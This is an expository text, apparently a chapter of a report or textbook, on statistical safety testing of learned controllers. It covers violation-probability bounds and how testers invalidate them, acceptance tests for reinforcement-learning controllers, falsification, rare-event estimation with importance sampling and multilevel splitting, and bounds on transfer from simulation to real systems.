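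Taghieh and Park (2026), in *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control*, show how large this variation can be. Their controller has to keep the generators of a simulated power grid within 0.5 Hz of their normal frequency after a fault. It predicts the next frequencies and keeps a margin for prediction error. Taghieh and Park set this margin by conformal prediction from 41 runs, so that it should be large enough throughout at least 95% of new runs. With so few runs, the true percentage is below 95% for 39% of possible calibration sets, and below 89% for 5% of them.

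In their test, the margin was large enough in 38 of 42 new runs (90%). Even if the guarantee holds, there is a 19% chance that the margin would be too small in four or more runs, so this result is not evidence against the guarantee.

The method scores each run once, by its largest prediction error relative to the expected size of that error, instead of scoring each moment. Moments from the same run are not independent. The controller also chooses when to certify that the next frequency will stay within the limits, so a guarantee for an average moment could fail at the moments it chooses.

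Changing the controller can break exchangeability. Taghieh and Park collected their calibration runs with the margin switched off, and switching it on changes the controller's commands, so they call the guarantee approximate. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out the same weakness for networks that interpret sensor data, because a new controller visits different states. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound how often the network makes errors in each state. These error rates don't depend on how often the controller visits the state, although they can still change with the surroundings.

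### How testers break the bound

All of these bounds rely on two assumptions that are easy to violate by accident: that the runs are independent, and that the tester chose the controller and the number of runs without looking at the results.

**Dependent runs.** Suppose a tester runs the cart 30 times in each of ten rooms, and the cart crashes whenever the floor is wet, as it is in 10% of rooms. There is a 35% chance that all ten rooms are dry. If they are, the tester sees 300 safe runs and reports a bound of 0.99%, although the true violation probability is 10%. The 300 runs cover only ten independently chosen rooms, and ten safe runs give a bound of 26%. *Physical AI* notes that real robot trials can also share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation.

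The simplest remedy is to draw a new environment for every run. If that is impractical, the tester can use the two-level method in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026). The method first uses repeated runs to find a lower bound on the controller's performance in each sampled environment. It then counts how many of these bounds fall short of the requirement and uses that count to calculate what share of new environments will meet the requirement. The final figure allows for errors at both levels. In one experiment, the controller ran 1,000 times in each of 200 sampled versions of a small navigation task. The method's guarantee concerns average performance in a new environment and does not bound the probability that a single run there will fail.

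**Stopping when the results look good.** A tester who restarts the count after every collision and stops after 300 safe runs in a row will eventually certify almost any controller. The mistake is usually less obvious. GS and colleagues suggest saving time by adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. Giving up early is harmless because it can only reduce the number of passes, but passing a controller early makes it easier for an unsafe one to pass. Suppose a tester follows their list and passes a controller that has no failures after 45 runs, or at most one after 77, two after 105 or three after 132. A controller that fails in exactly 5% of runs then passes 20% of the time instead of the intended 10%, because it has four chances to pass.

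Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if a tester keeps recalculating an ordinary confidence interval, including Clopper–Pearson, as runs accumulate, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point. They found this error in most earlier work on estimating how likely a system with unknown probabilities is to reach a goal.

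If the tester plans a fixed number of checks, they can divide the allowed error among them. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and the bound after 300 safe runs rises from 0.99% to 1.45%. A confidence sequence removes the need for a plan, because its bounds are all valid together, however long the test lasts. One type that Kueffner and colleagues describe compares how well two explanations predicted the results. The first is a candidate value of p, and the second is an average over all values from 0 to 1. After n safe runs, the ratio of the second to the first is

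1 / ((n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If p is the true probability, the average value of this ratio stays at 1 throughout the test, and a standard result limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 5%. The tester can therefore rule out every p for which the ratio exceeds 20, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n)

After 300 safe runs, this bound is 2.9%. It reaches 1% after 984 safe runs, compared with 299 for the ordinary bound, so the ordinary one is better for a tester who knows the number of runs in advance.

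**Picking the best of many controllers.** Suppose 20 controllers each fail in 1% of runs. The chance that at least one of them completes 300 runs safely is 63%, so a tester who reports only the best one will probably announce a bound of 0.99%, which is below the true failure rate. Saved versions of one controller from different stages of training also count as separate controllers. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of controllers, as in the previous section. With 20 controllers, it raises the bound after 300 safe runs to 2.0%. Alternatively, the tester can choose the best controller from the first set of runs and test it on 300 new runs. If all of those are safe, the bound is 0.99%.

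Finding out which of two controllers is better takes even more runs. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs of each controller. By a similar calculation, distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each.

**Retuning on the test runs.** If a tester finds three collisions, adjusts the controller until it passes those three cases, and repeats the same 300 starting states, a clean result mainly shows that the adjustments worked on these states. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies this problem in AI agents that judge changes to themselves on a benchmark they have used before. For a controller, the simplest solution is to draw fresh runs after the last change and use them once. Krasowski and colleagues do this in their final test. Their repeated search for a larger range reuses the full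 confidence level at each step, but this does not affect the guarantee for the trained controller, which depends only on the final runs.

### CORE-RL: an acceptance test for twelve controllers

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers who can send states to a supplier's trained controller and receive its commands, but cannot look inside it. They tested CORE-RL on three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged robot called an ant has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other two, a car and a simpler "point" robot have to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

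For each task they trained one controller with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that maximise reward. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag add a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjust it during training to keep the safety cost below a limit. With only one controller per algorithm and task, the results are informative about these twelve controllers but are only weak evidence about which algorithm is best.

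A run counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task, or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. GS and colleagues ran each controller 10,000 times in every setting and accepted it if the Clopper–Pearson bound was at most 5%. They applied a Bonferroni correction so that the bounds for all nine noise settings in a group hold together with 90% confidence. The results without noise were as follows, with the upper bounds in brackets:

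| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% (99.3%) | 19.5% (20.4%) | 10.6% (11.3%) |
| PPO-Lag | 80.9% (81.8%) | 13.7% (14.5%) | 7.8% (8.4%) |
| TRPO | 99.9% (99.9%) | 19.7% (20.6%) | 12.3% (13.1%) |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.8% (1.0%) | 4.60% (5.10%) | 2.9% (3.3%) |

Only two of the twelve controllers passed, partly because failing the task counted as a failure, as did exceeding the safety budget. The car's PPO-Lag controller exceeded the safety budget in only 3.7% of runs and would have passed on safety alone, but it failed the task in 10.1%. The car's PPO controller completed the task in every run but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5%.

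The TRPO-Lag controller for the car failed in 4.60% of runs, which is below the 5% limit, but GS and colleagues rejected it because the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.10%. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. The rejection means only that 10,000 runs were too few to rule out a failure probability above 5% at the chosen confidence. At the same failure rate, about 16,000 runs would have been enough.

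When a failure rate is this close to the limit, whether the controller passes depends on luck. The same controller passed when GS and colleagues added random noise to its motor commands, with failure rates of 4.44% and 4.35% at the two noise levels. The noise probably didn't help, because differences of this size easily arise by chance.

They set the noise as a share of each quantity's range. With normally distributed noise, the TRPO-Lag controllers failed in these shares of runs:

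| Noise | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Motor commands, 10% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Sensors, 5% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 38.9% |
| Both, 10% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 68.2% |

Sensor noise impaired the controllers far more than motor noise did on all three tasks, but it also made some of them look safer. On the ant task, TRPO exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of runs without noise and in none of the 10,000 runs with 5% sensor noise, while its task failure rate rose from 1.5% to 93.6%. PPO and PPO-Lag showed the same pattern. The robots probably stayed within the budget because they could barely run, and so could not exceed the speed limit.

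GS and colleagues also delayed the car's commands by one, two or five time steps. The TRPO-Lag controller passed in seven of the 12 combinations of delay and motor noise, including all six with a delay of two or five steps, and failed all three without a delay. These results contradict their statement that the controller was not reliable under delay. Delay had little effect on the failure rate, which was 4.6% with no delay and 4.2% with five steps, although the average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6. Changing the layout of the course had a much larger effect, with even a "mild" change raising the failure rate to 18.9%.

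The same test uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute a lower bound on average reward. For the point robot's TRPO-Lag controller, the average reward was 21.7 and the bound was −278.3, which is too low to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a correction proportional to the range of possible rewards, and a correction of 300 after 10,000 runs implies an assumed range of about 20,000. The average rewards on this task were all between 0 and 30. If the true limits were 100 apart, the correction would be 1.5. On the ant task, where the average reward was 2,863, the same correction of 300 gave a usable bound of 2,563.

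### What the bound leaves out

Like any count of violations, the bound ignores near misses and severity, so the tester should report the worst score as well.

The bound can also depend heavily on how much safety cost a run may accumulate before it counts as a violation. GS and colleagues trained the Lag controllers to keep their average safety cost below 25, but allowed a cost of 100 in the test. They then recalculated the results for the ant's TRPO-Lag controller under small, bounded disturbances, using lower limits. The average bound was 3.2% with a limit of 100, 38% with 50 and 80% with 25. Many of the runs were only a little over the lower limits.

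A violation probability is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each run lasts and how many runs the fleet makes. The cart's runs last 5 seconds, so 300 of them add up to 25 minutes, and a bound of 0.99% per run allows for about seven collisions in an hour of continuous operation. If collisions happen at a steady average rate, T hours without one give a 95% upper bound of about 3/T collisions per hour. Showing that the rate is below one collision per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of operation without a collision. In a fleet of 1,000 carts that each make 100 runs a day, a violation probability of one in a million per run means a collision every ten days on average.

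Finally, the bound applies only to the test distribution. Taghieh and Park saw no violation after any certified moment in their 42 test runs. They then simulated a fault that permanently disconnected a power line, a combination the test distribution did not include. After one such fault, the controller certified four moments in quick succession, and each time the next frequency was outside the limits.

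## Finding rare violations and estimating their probability

Ruling out a violation probability above one in a million takes about three million safe runs. In simulation, a tester can avoid most of those runs by choosing starting states and disturbances that are likely to cause a violation. Testers do this to find violations so that engineers can fix their causes, and to estimate how often violations would happen in normal use.

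Success at finding violations helps little with estimating their probability, and vice versa. For example, a search can find a violation that would almost never happen in practice. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) warn in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that such searches often return exotic scenarios, which do not help engineers decide what to fix first. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) write in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that showing failures exist is trivial in city driving, so their frequency is more informative.

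### Falsification

Falsification turns testing into an optimisation problem. The tester sets limits on the starting states and disturbances, and a program looks for the run with the lowest robustness within them. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an early version, a random walk guided by the score:

1. Choose a starting state and disturbances, x, simulate the run and compute its robustness f(x).
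2. If f(x) is negative, stop and report the violation.
3. Otherwise, change x at random to get x′, and simulate that run.
4. If f(x′) is no higher than f(x), move to x′. If it is higher, move to x′ with probability e^(−β(f(x′) − f(x))), and otherwise stay at x.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 sometimes accepts a worse run so that the search can leave a local minimum, where every small change raises the score although a violation exists elsewhere. The setting β controls how often this happens. With β = 10 and scores in metres, the search accepts a move from a score of 0.1 to 0.3 with a probability of 14%. In centimetres, the same difference is 20 instead of 0.2, and the search almost never accepts the move. Abbas and colleagues therefore adjust β during the search so that it accepts about half of the proposed changes.

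Adjusting β does not help when the predicates within a formula have different scales. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,500 rpm. In the current run they peak at 100 km/h and 4,300 rpm, so the margins are 20 and 200, and the score is 20. A change in the throttle brings the engine to 4,450 rpm and lowers the top speed to 95 km/h. The engine is now 50 rpm from a violation, but the score has risen to 25, so the search treats the change as a step away from a violation. If the tester divides each margin by its limit, the score falls from 0.044 to 0.011, and the search moves towards the violation.

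Newer tools learn to predict which tests are close to failure. In Peltomäki and Porres's OGAN, one neural network learns to predict a test's robustness, and a second learns to generate tests with low predicted robustness. The tool simulates a promising test, adds the result to its training data and repeats. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, start from a network that generates whole scenarios and weight each scenario by e^(βS), where S is a learned estimate of how close it is to failure. They prove that this raises the share of failures only if failing scenarios tend to get higher scores than safe ones.

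### What a failed search means

A search may find no violation because it tested the wrong inputs. Peltomäki and Porres compared OGAN with tools from a 2023 competition, in which each tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs per requirement. For a requirement on the gap between the last two cars in a line of five, OGAN and ARISTEO found no violation in 15,000 runs each. FORESEE found a violation in nine of its ten attempts, after about 600 runs on average. For a pacemaker requirement, OGAN found a violation in every attempt and FORESEE found none.

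The tester can't apply the zero-failure bound from the previous section to those 15,000 runs either. That bound assumes independent draws from the test distribution, but a search chooses each run based on earlier results. Most of the runs may be near one local minimum, with hardly any testing elsewhere.

The number of runs needed to find a violation can show when a requirement becomes harder to break, but it does not measure the probability of a violation. One benchmark in the comparison tests a neural network controller that holds a magnet at a target position. If the magnet strays too far, it must return within 2 seconds and then stay close to the target for another second. With a tolerance of about 3% of the target, OGAN found a violation in all ten attempts, after 120 runs on average. With a tolerance of about 4%, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and those seven took about 608 runs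 on average.

### Searching for likely violations

Adaptive stress testing searches for plausible violations. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and earns more reward for probable ones. If the run ends without a collision, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance from a collision.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the commercial planning software of a self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the agent controls the errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They also tested DiFS, which generates sequences of errors with a diffusion model, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on these and repeats. Both methods first trained on 1,000 runs.

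| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 9 runs (3%) | −1,491 |

Both methods chose the errors to cause collisions, so neither percentage is the truck's collision probability. The plain runs give a valid bound of 0.15% on that probability, at 95% confidence.

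Adaptive stress testing produced many more collisions, but Warner and colleagues found that it tends to repeat a single pattern. The DiFS collisions were more varied and required much more probable errors. In five of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck could still have prevented the crash by braking, so Warner and colleagues attribute these to the planner. In the other four, the truck could no longer have stopped in time.

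### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also makes violations more common, but then corrects for having done so. The tester draws N runs from a proposal distribution q instead of the test distribution d, and computes

estimated violation probability = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · Iᵢ, with wᵢ = d(run i)/q(run i)

Here Iᵢ is 1 if run i breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is small when run i is more likely under the proposal than in reality.

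Suppose the floor is wet in one run in 1,000, and the cart hits the wall in 10% of runs on a wet floor and never on a dry one. The true violation probability is then one in 10,000. The tester does 1,000 runs, makes the floor wet in half of them, and sees about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001. The typical error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 526,000 runs for the same accuracy.

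If a new disturbance xₜ acts at every step, the weight is a product over the steps:

w = Π d(xₜ | sₜ)/q(xₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, point out that everything else cancels. The tester can therefore treat the controller and the plant as black boxes and needs only the probabilities of the disturbances. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal gives some probability to every violation that could really happen.

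The best proposal would draw only violating runs, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every run's weight would then equal the violation probability, so a single run would give it exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing that probability, but the cross-entropy method approaches it in stages. It simulates a batch of runs, fits a new proposal to those with the lowest robustness, and repeats with a lower robustness threshold each time.

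### When the weights become extreme

A product of 100 ratios can be extremely large or small. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, had this problem when testing a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle in its camera images. In the test, the car ahead braked suddenly, and a gap below 2 m counted as a crash. Simulated images differ too much from real ones to test the detector directly, so they trained a second network on real images to predict how likely the detector is to spot a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, its position and how much of it is hidden. At each of 100 steps, the simulator used this probability to draw a detection or a miss.

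| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection probability set to 50% | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection probability set to 50% | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 50% proposal causes many crashes, but not the most likely ones. Suppose the detector works 99% of the time, and a crash requires seven misses in a row at the end of the run. The most likely crash has 93 detections followed by seven misses, with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Under the 50% proposal, the same run has a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the tester will never see it. If it did appear, its weight would be about 5 × 10¹⁵. The crashes that do appear contain dozens of misses, most of them not needed for the crash, and such runs contribute almost nothing to the true probability.

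The adaptive proposal used ten training stages of 100 runs each. It kept the detection rate normal while the cars were far apart and lowered it only when a missed detection could cause a crash.

Repeating the test does not reliably expose this failure. Over ten repetitions, the first 50% estimate had a standard error of only 18%, although it was about 10³³ times lower than the adaptive estimate. Its rise by a factor of about 18,000 when the number of runs went from 100 to 1,000 was a better warning. The adaptive estimate had a standard error of 76%, so at best it gives the order of magnitude.

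One way to limit the damage from a bad proposal is to draw a random tenth of the runs from the test distribution and treat the whole mixture as the proposal. No weight can then exceed 10, and the variance is never higher than that of plain sampling with a tenth as many runs. However, this does not find the crashes that the original proposal misses.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal distribution. It reaches rare violations through a series of robustness thresholds, each lower than the last. If 10% of the cart's runs score below 0.3, 10% of those score below 0.2, and 10% of those break the rule, the violation probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The adaptive version that Norden and colleagues describe chooses its thresholds as it goes. With a share of 0.1 per level, it works like this:

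1. Simulate N runs from the test distribution and sort them by robustness.
2. Set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring tenth of the runs fall below it.
3. Discard the other runs and replace them with copies of the ones that remain.
4. Change the starting states and disturbances of the copies in small random steps. Accept steps by a rule that respects the test distribution, and reject any that lifts the score back above the threshold.
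5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives 0.1 as the usual share of runs that reach the next level, so a one-in-a-million violation takes six levels. With N runs at a level, the estimate of a share s has a relative variance of (1 − s)/(sN), which is 0.009 for s = 0.1 and N = 1,000. If the levels are independent, the variances add up to 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, for a relative error of √0.054, or 23%. This takes about 6,000 runs, while plain sampling needs about 18.5 million for the same error.

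The advantage grows as violations become rarer. Estimating a one-in-a-billion violation probability with an error of 28% takes nine levels and about 9,000 runs. Plain sampling would need 12 billion runs for the same error.

These figures are idealised because step 4 also requires simulations. If each copy takes ten small steps, the one-in-a-million estimate needs about 46,000 simulations: 1,000 at the start, then 9,000 for the 900 copies at each of the other five levels. Copies of the same run also remain similar, a weakness that *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes. If 1,000 related runs carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the error rises from 23% to 43%.

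Splitting also needs a score that falls gradually as a run gets closer to a violation. If the formula is based on a bumper switch that records +1 until the cart hits the wall, all safe runs get the same score, so there are no intermediate thresholds.

*SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking temporal logic requirements, includes splitting, which took 8.3 seconds on a collision scenario with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling took 4,200 seconds, but it ran on an ordinary processor while splitting ran on a graphics processor, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from splitting itself.

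### Splitting on learned systems

Norden and colleagues used splitting in 2019 to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that interprets camera images with neural networks. They simulated ten seconds of motorway driving with five other vehicles, and varied the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other drivers. A run failed if the time to collision dropped below 0.1 seconds. This happened in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with plain sampling. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient.

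The failures fell into four groups, which differed mainly in weather and the vehicles' relative speeds. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of this warning and accelerated into the car. Testing the two components separately would have missed the problem.

Sinha and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling and with their own method, neural bridge sampling. Their method replaces the sharp thresholds with a gradually increasing penalty. It uses the slope of the score to choose the changes, and a neural network to reshape the search space. All three methods had the same number of simulations. The typical errors over ten trials were:

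| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, neural network controller | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

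Splitting worked well for the rockets, which used conventional controllers, but it barely helped with the two racing policies, which steer from images. It did worse than plain sampling on the mountain car, whose failures lie in a thin, sharply curved region that small random steps explore poorly. This fits the earlier point that a neural network's failures can occur in small, irregular pockets, although three learned controllers are too few to establish a pattern.

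A formal proof guaranteed that the controller would bring the mountain car to its goal from every starting position in a given range, provided the car started at rest. The failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover. The racing policies had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but policy A failed about 2.6 times as often as policy B.

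### Missed failure regions

A method that finds one type of failure can miss another. Delecki and colleagues tested several methods on an inverted pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right, with a failure probability of about two in 100,000. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, a version of the cross-entropy method pushed the pendulum in only one direction and so missed half of the failures. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the agreement between trials would have trusted these estimates. Delecki and colleagues' own method, whose proposal distribution depends on the pendulum's state, found both directions and was 4% too low on average.

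The problem still appears in one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), where the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions and too many from a third, comparatively rare one. Splitting can have the same problem, because all the copies may descend from runs in one region. Kanjilal and Bect choose the levels so that runs survive in several directions at once (*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, 2026).

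### The disturbance model

All of these estimates depend on the assumed probabilities of the disturbances. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) can handle almost any noise distribution for a black-box system, but the tester has to know that distribution. The OpenPilot estimate depends on a model of how other people drive. It also comes from a simulator that lacked the radar most cars with OpenPilot have.

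The rarer the event, the more a small error in the model matters. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their detector model leaves out weather and time of day. If fog hid the car ahead throughout one trip in a million, the crash probability would be at least 200 million times their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors as large as a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring the truck's actual errors. They argue that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. This approach is reasonable for finding weaknesses but would be risky for estimating a probability, because their model draws a new error at every step. That makes an error that persists in one direction extremely unlikely in the model, although a badly calibrated sensor would produce one constantly.

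### Approximate errors and exact bounds

The error estimates for these methods usually come from the spread of the results and assume that the sample includes every important kind of failure. An exact bound does not make this assumption, and it can be far higher. In the wet-floor example, the tester saw 50 collisions in 500 wet runs and none in 500 dry ones. Clopper–Pearson bounds, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with 95% confidence, put the collision probability at no more than 13% on wet floors and 0.74% on dry ones. Since 99.9% of real runs are on dry floors, the combined bound is 0.75%, which is 75 times the estimate of 0.01%. It is also higher than the 0.3% bound that 1,000 safe runs from plain sampling would give, because the tester spent half of the runs on wet floors.

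The estimate of 0.01% is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that dry floors are safe, which must come from a separate source, such as a proof or many more dry runs. Toward tighter guarantees, Scher and colleagues derive error bounds for linear systems, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with certified failure probabilities for chosen sets of starting states.

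Testers can also check a rare-event method on a stricter requirement, such as a clearance of 0.6 m instead of 0.4 m. More runs violate the stricter requirement, so plain sampling can estimate the violation probability with a practical number of runs. If the rare-event method gives a different estimate at 0.6 m, testers should not trust it at 0.4 m. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a type of failure that makes up a negligible share of the violations at 0.6 m may account for most of them at 0.4 m.

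## Judging whether test results hold in other conditions

A violation probability of 0.1% measured in simulation applies to the real machine only if the simulator and the machine behave alike. Running more simulations cannot show whether they do.

### The transfer theorem

One way to connect the two is to limit how far apart their runs can be. Take a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state and meet the same random events, such as the same gusts. Suppose that the two states never differ by more than D at any moment, and that this holds for every such pair. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that

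risk on the real system ≤ risk in simulation + D

where risk can be the value-at-risk or the conditional value-at-risk of the negative robustness.

Each real run scores at most D below its matching simulated run, by the earlier argument about two nearby runs, so its loss is at most D higher. Raising every loss by exactly D would raise both risk measures by D, and neither measure can rise when losses fall. The real risk is therefore at most D higher than the simulated risk.

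The predicates have to be signed distances, or the tester has to multiply D by their Lipschitz constant. The theorem also holds for the mean and worst-case scores, but not for the violation probability. For example, a cart that scores 0.1 in every simulated run never breaks its rule in simulation, but with D = 0.15 it could break the rule in every real run. The real violation probability is at most the probability that a simulated run scores below D, so the tester can work that out instead.

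The theorem also implies that if one controller's simulated risk is at least 2D lower than another's, the first controller is no riskier on the real system, because each controller's real risk differs from its simulated risk by at most D.

### Three ways to find D

The first method calculates D from Lipschitz constants. If the two systems follow the same equations and differ only in their noise, the gap between their runs obeys

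D(t+1) = a · D(t) + b, with D(0) = 0

Here b is the most that the difference in noise can add to the gap in one step. The factor a is the plant's sensitivity to its state, plus the product of three other sensitivities: the plant's to commands, the controller's to measurements and the sensor's to the state. With a = 1.1 and b = 1 cm, the limit on the gap is 16 cm after 10 steps and 11.6 m after 50. This limit is pessimistic because it treats the controller's reaction as widening the gap even when the reaction would close it.

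Incremental stability avoids this growth. In an incrementally stable system, the gap between two runs depends only on how much their disturbances differ, however long the runs last. With a = 0.9 in the formula above, the gap never exceeds 10 cm. Every stable linear system has this property, but for a neural network controller someone has to prove it.

The third method is to run both systems in pairs and measure the gaps. This also works when the equations differ, but both runs in a pair need the same random events, which is possible with two simulators and rarely with hardware. A new pair can have a larger gap than any measured so far, but after 5,000 pairs the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.06% of new pairs will.

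Since most gaps are smaller than the largest, Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a version that replaces D with the risk of the gap. It holds for the conditional value-at-risk but not for the value-at-risk. Suppose 6% of simulated runs have a loss of 1 and the rest −1, and a different 6% of pairs have a gap of 2 and the rest none. At level 0.9, the two values-at-risk are −1 and 0, so the formula gives −1 as an upper bound on the real value-at-risk. But 12% of real runs can have a loss of 1, so the real value-at-risk can be 1. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the value-at-risk lacks the necessary property, but still apply the formula to it. A tester can repair the formula by using level 0.95 for both parts, since at most 5% of runs then exceed each limit, and at most 10% exceed either.

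### Six racing-car controllers and three sensor models

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the theory in 2022 on a simulated model car that drives through a right-hand turn in a hallway. A laser sensor measures the distance to the walls along 21 rays. The researchers trained six neural network controllers with accurate sensor readings plus a little noise, then tested each controller in 50,000 runs with each of three sensor models:

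- The training model.
- A dropped-ray model, in which five random rays fail for the whole run, as they might on reflective surfaces.
- A learned model, in which a neural network trained on data from the real car imitates its sensor readings.

The table gives upper bounds on the risk at level 0.9, with 95% confidence. Positive values are bad.

| Controller | VaR, training | VaR, dropped rays | VaR, learned | CVaR, training | CVaR, dropped rays | CVaR, learned |
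|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 | −0.044 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 | −0.030 | 0.201 | 0.184 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 | −0.056 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

All six controllers looked safe on the sensor model they had trained with but unsafe on the other two. The ranking changed too. Controller 1 had the lowest value-at-risk on the training model and the highest on the learned one, while controller 6 went from fifth place to first.

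The dropped-ray test predicted the learned model's ranking of the controllers much better than the training model did, especially in the tail. On a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order), the dropped-ray and learned-model rankings had a correlation of 0.94 by conditional value-at-risk. By value-at-risk the correlation was 0.60, partly because controller 4 came first with dropped rays but had a bad tail. The training model's ranking by value-at-risk had a correlation of −0.37 with the learned model's. Six controllers are too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

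The learned sensor model is also only an approximation of the real car. To check it, the researchers fed real sensor recordings from a straight stretch of hallway to the controllers and compared the steering commands with those under each model. The average change needed to turn one set of commands into the other was 0.9 to 2.4 for the learned model and 2.0 to 7.9 for the other two. The learned model was the closest for every controller, but for controller 5 the commands under the model still looked quite different from the real ones. The study did not measure any controller's risk on the real car.

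### Why the worst-case bound was useless

The researchers then used 5,000 paired runs to predict the risk on the learned model from the risk with dropped rays. For controller 6, the largest gap between paired runs was 2.81. Adding this to the dropped-ray value of 0.03 gives a bound of 2.84, compared with a measured 0.05. The bound is valid but too loose to base a decision on. For the conditional value-at-risk, the less strict version of the theorem gave 1.63, compared with a measured 0.10.

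Much of a gap like this can be harmless. If two cars take the same path at 3 m/s, one a second behind the other, they stay 3 m apart even though both keep the same distance from the walls. The paired runs were also unnecessary here, because they included 5,000 runs on the learned model, and scoring those directly would have given a far tighter bound.

Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, count a difference between the model and the real system only when the model passes and the real system fails. For each such pair, they record the margin by which the model passed. The largest margin becomes the score that simulated runs must exceed. If the real cart fails in four pairs that passed in simulation, with simulated scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11, the tester requires a simulated score above 0.11.

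In one example, a system has to end within 0.5 of a target. The worst-case gap between the model and the system was 0.43, and using it as the margin would shrink the target's radius to 0.07. The paper's own margin was zero, because the model and the system differed only in a quantity that did not affect success.

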